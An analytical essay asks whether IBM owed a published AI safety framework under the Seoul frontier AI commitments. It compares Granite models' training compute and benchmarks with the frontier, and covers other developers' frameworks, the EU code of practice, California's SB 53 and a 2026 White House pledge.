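IBM could reasonably argue that it did not owe a safety framework, because the Seoul commitments apply only to frontier AI and in February 2025 its own models were small and well behind the best. IBM did not make this argument in its post that month, but it is probably the best defence of such a thin response. The assessors who faulted IBM for having no framework assumed that it owed one.

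The pledge's wording gives the defence some support. In the text archived by AGORA, signatories agree to develop and deploy "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly, and to demonstrate "how they have achieved this" by publishing a safety framework. A company with no frontier models arguably has nothing to demonstrate, so the defence depends largely on how far Granite was from the frontier.

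### Size and training compute

When IBM published its post, its current language models were the Granite 3.1 series, released in December 2024. The largest has 8.1 billion weights, according to IBM's documentation page, *Granite-3.1-8B-Base*. IBM trained it on 12 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word.

Multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives a rough estimate of training compute. For each token, a model performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each weight should change. For Granite this gives:

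6 × 8 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²³ operations

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 17 times the estimate. IBM gave Stanford CRFM a figure very close to the estimate, 5.66 × 10²³ operations for training Granite 3.0 8B, which Granite 3.1 extends. IBM calculated this from the measured speed of its chips and the hours they ran. All the computing for the Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, took 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about half the EU's threshold for a single model.

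IBM's models have grown since then. The largest Granite 4.1 model, from 2026, has 30 billion weights, and IBM trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, according to IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs*. The table compares both Granite models with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model that Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The scores are for the base models, before any training to follow instructions.

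| | Granite 3.1 8B | Granite 4.1 30B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | 2026 | July 2024 |
| Weights | 8.1 billion | 30 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 trillion | About 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Estimated training compute | 5.8 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Share of the EU's threshold | 6% | 27% | 380% |
| MMLU score | 63% | 78% | 85% |

Granite 4.2, the newest series, comes in the same sizes as 4.1. Its 8-billion-weight model starts from the 4.1 base model, according to IBM's *Granite-4.2-8B*, and the larger one probably does too. IBM then added more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. The formula does not measure this extra training well, but a model with 30 billion weights would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, so the extra training is unlikely to have brought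 any 4.2 model to that level.

However, compute is only a rough guide to capability. Granite 4.1 30B's estimated compute is about one-fourteenth of Llama 3.1 405B's, yet its MMLU score is only seven points lower. This is a reason not to rule a model out on compute alone, and the Seoul definition depends on capabilities in any case.

### What the models can do

Granite was far behind the leading models in early 2025, especially in mathematics. IBM told Stanford CRFM that Granite solved 8% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. IBM reported this figure some months after the Paris summit, so the model was probably newer than Granite 3.1. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reported 80% for its R1 model in January 2025.

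Later in February, IBM (2025) described its strategy as delivering "smaller, specialized AI models for enterprises". It was not trying to lead the field, and it has since promoted its models' small size. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* notes that one model with three billion weights needs only four gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer.

IBM's newest models are much better than its earlier ones but still behind the leading models. Granite 4.2 30B scores 57% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, according to IBM's *Granite* product page. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and stronger models have come out since. The page compares Granite 4.2 30B with two open models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super 120B, but not with the leading commercial ones.

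Granite probably never qualified as frontier AI under the pledge's definition. But that definition is relative to the best current models, so the pledge does not cover a model IBM now gives away that is roughly as capable as some of the best models were at the time of the Paris summit. DeepSeek's R1, one of those models, scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2025, below the newest Granite. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored about 72% and Granite 4.2 30B scores 66%. These comparisons are rough, since test conditions differ and some models have seen the SWE-bench problems during training.

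A capability that was dangerous in 2025 does not become safe just because newer models are stronger. Granite 4.2 is probably not dangerous, because OpenAI and Anthropic tested their own models from early 2025 and judged that those models did not need the strictest safeguards. IBM's own safety tests are not enough to determine whether Granite 4.2 is dangerous.

### Why smaller developers still published

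IBM knew the definition when it signed, and it had no frontier model then either. It may have expected to build one, or it may have understood that it had to publish a framework only once it had such a model. The second reading is possible, but the governments announced that each named company would publish its framework by the Paris summit. If IBM thought it was exempt, it could have said so in the February post.

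A strict reading of the definition would also exempt too many companies. Very few developers have a model that matches the most advanced ones at any given time, so most signatories would have had no obligations. Several signatories that weren't leading the field evidently read it less strictly. METR lists frameworks from Cohere, the South Korean internet company Naver, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models.

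Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* is the most useful precedent for IBM. If one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, Magic would put a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities in place before releasing the model or developing it much further. A programming score is a crude proxy for the ability to cause severe harm, but outsiders can check it. In its framework, Naver instead planned to reassess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold.

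Samsung's case is even closer to IBM's, because its framework covers AI that runs on the user's device. Phone models have to be small, and many are smaller than Granite. The framework may not fulfil the pledge, but Samsung at least wrote one for the kind of AI it makes.

METR has also drafted an example, "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", for developers whose models are below the frontier. METR describes its drafts as illustrative and does not recommend them. IBM may not have had this draft in February 2025.

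IBM could have written something similar in a page or two, stating that no current Granite model was frontier AI, naming the test result that would change this, and promising to set thresholds before releasing any model that reached it. IBM had a practical reason to do so because it was planning larger models. In 2025 it told Stanford CRFM that it expected to add a Granite-4-Medium to the two smaller sizes by the end of the year.

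The scope argument therefore explains why IBM had no dangerous model to assess or withhold better than it explains why IBM published no framework. Paragraph IV of the pledge covers what a company will do if a model reaches "pre-defined thresholds", which the company has to define before any model reaches them.

### Other companies' frontier models

IBM also sells access to models it did not build, and by its own description it deploys frontier AI. In August 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI that would embed "OpenAI frontier models like GPT-5.6" in IBM Consulting Advantage, the platform its consultants use to deliver AI services to clients (IBM, 2026).

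Whether the Seoul commitments apply to this work depends on how the word "their" is read. On a narrow reading, GPT-5.6 is OpenAI's model, and OpenAI's safety framework covers it. Several of the commitments make sense only for a developer, such as assessing risks during training and protecting unreleased weights, and IBM can't do either of these for GPT-5.6.

The broader reading relies on the phrase "models and systems". A consulting platform that combines GPT-5.6 with software agents and access to a client's data is arguably IBM's own system, and it may well be as capable as the best systems elsewhere. IBM would also control things that OpenAI doesn't, such as which tools an agent can use and which networks it can enter. This control matters especially for cyberattacks, because the partnership combines OpenAI's models with IBM Autonomous Security, a service that uses several AI agents to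 respond to threats at machine speed.

The narrow reading fits a pledge mostly about building models better, and the governments would probably have spelled out a duty on resellers if they had intended one. But the broad reading is plausible enough that IBM should say which it accepts. The question already applied to IBM before the Paris deadline, because it had offered Llama 3.1 405B on its watsonx platform since July 2024.

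### Rules and pledges since the Paris summit

IBM has since signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which defines more clearly which models it covers. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that IBM was among the first 26 companies to sign. The code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding whether or not a company signs.

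The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk. At its current size, Granite falls under the first two. Of these, the copyright chapter probably matters more in practice, because the Act exempts most open-source models from much of the required documentation.

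IBM signed the whole code, unlike xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. If IBM trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, that chapter would require it to write a safety framework, including criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. The Commission can also classify a model below that level as posing systemic risk. IBM has therefore agreed to produce much the same document it promised at Seoul, but the code is clearer about when the document is required, and a regulator can check it.

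California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. IBM easily exceeds the revenue threshold, but the estimated training compute for Granite 4.1 30B is less than 3% of the compute threshold. Unless IBM has a far larger model that it hasn't disclosed, the law doesn't require it to publish a framework. Offering GPT-5.6 to clients doesn't change this, because the law defines frontier developers by the models they train.

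IBM is also missing from the latest American pledge. Six companies signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, accept independent audits and have a board-level committee review progress, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced no way to enforce the pledge.

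IBM's absence from the six signatories is only weak evidence that it is outside the frontier, because the signing followed a meeting with President Trump to which IBM may not have been invited. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign either, though both had published frameworks under the Seoul commitments.
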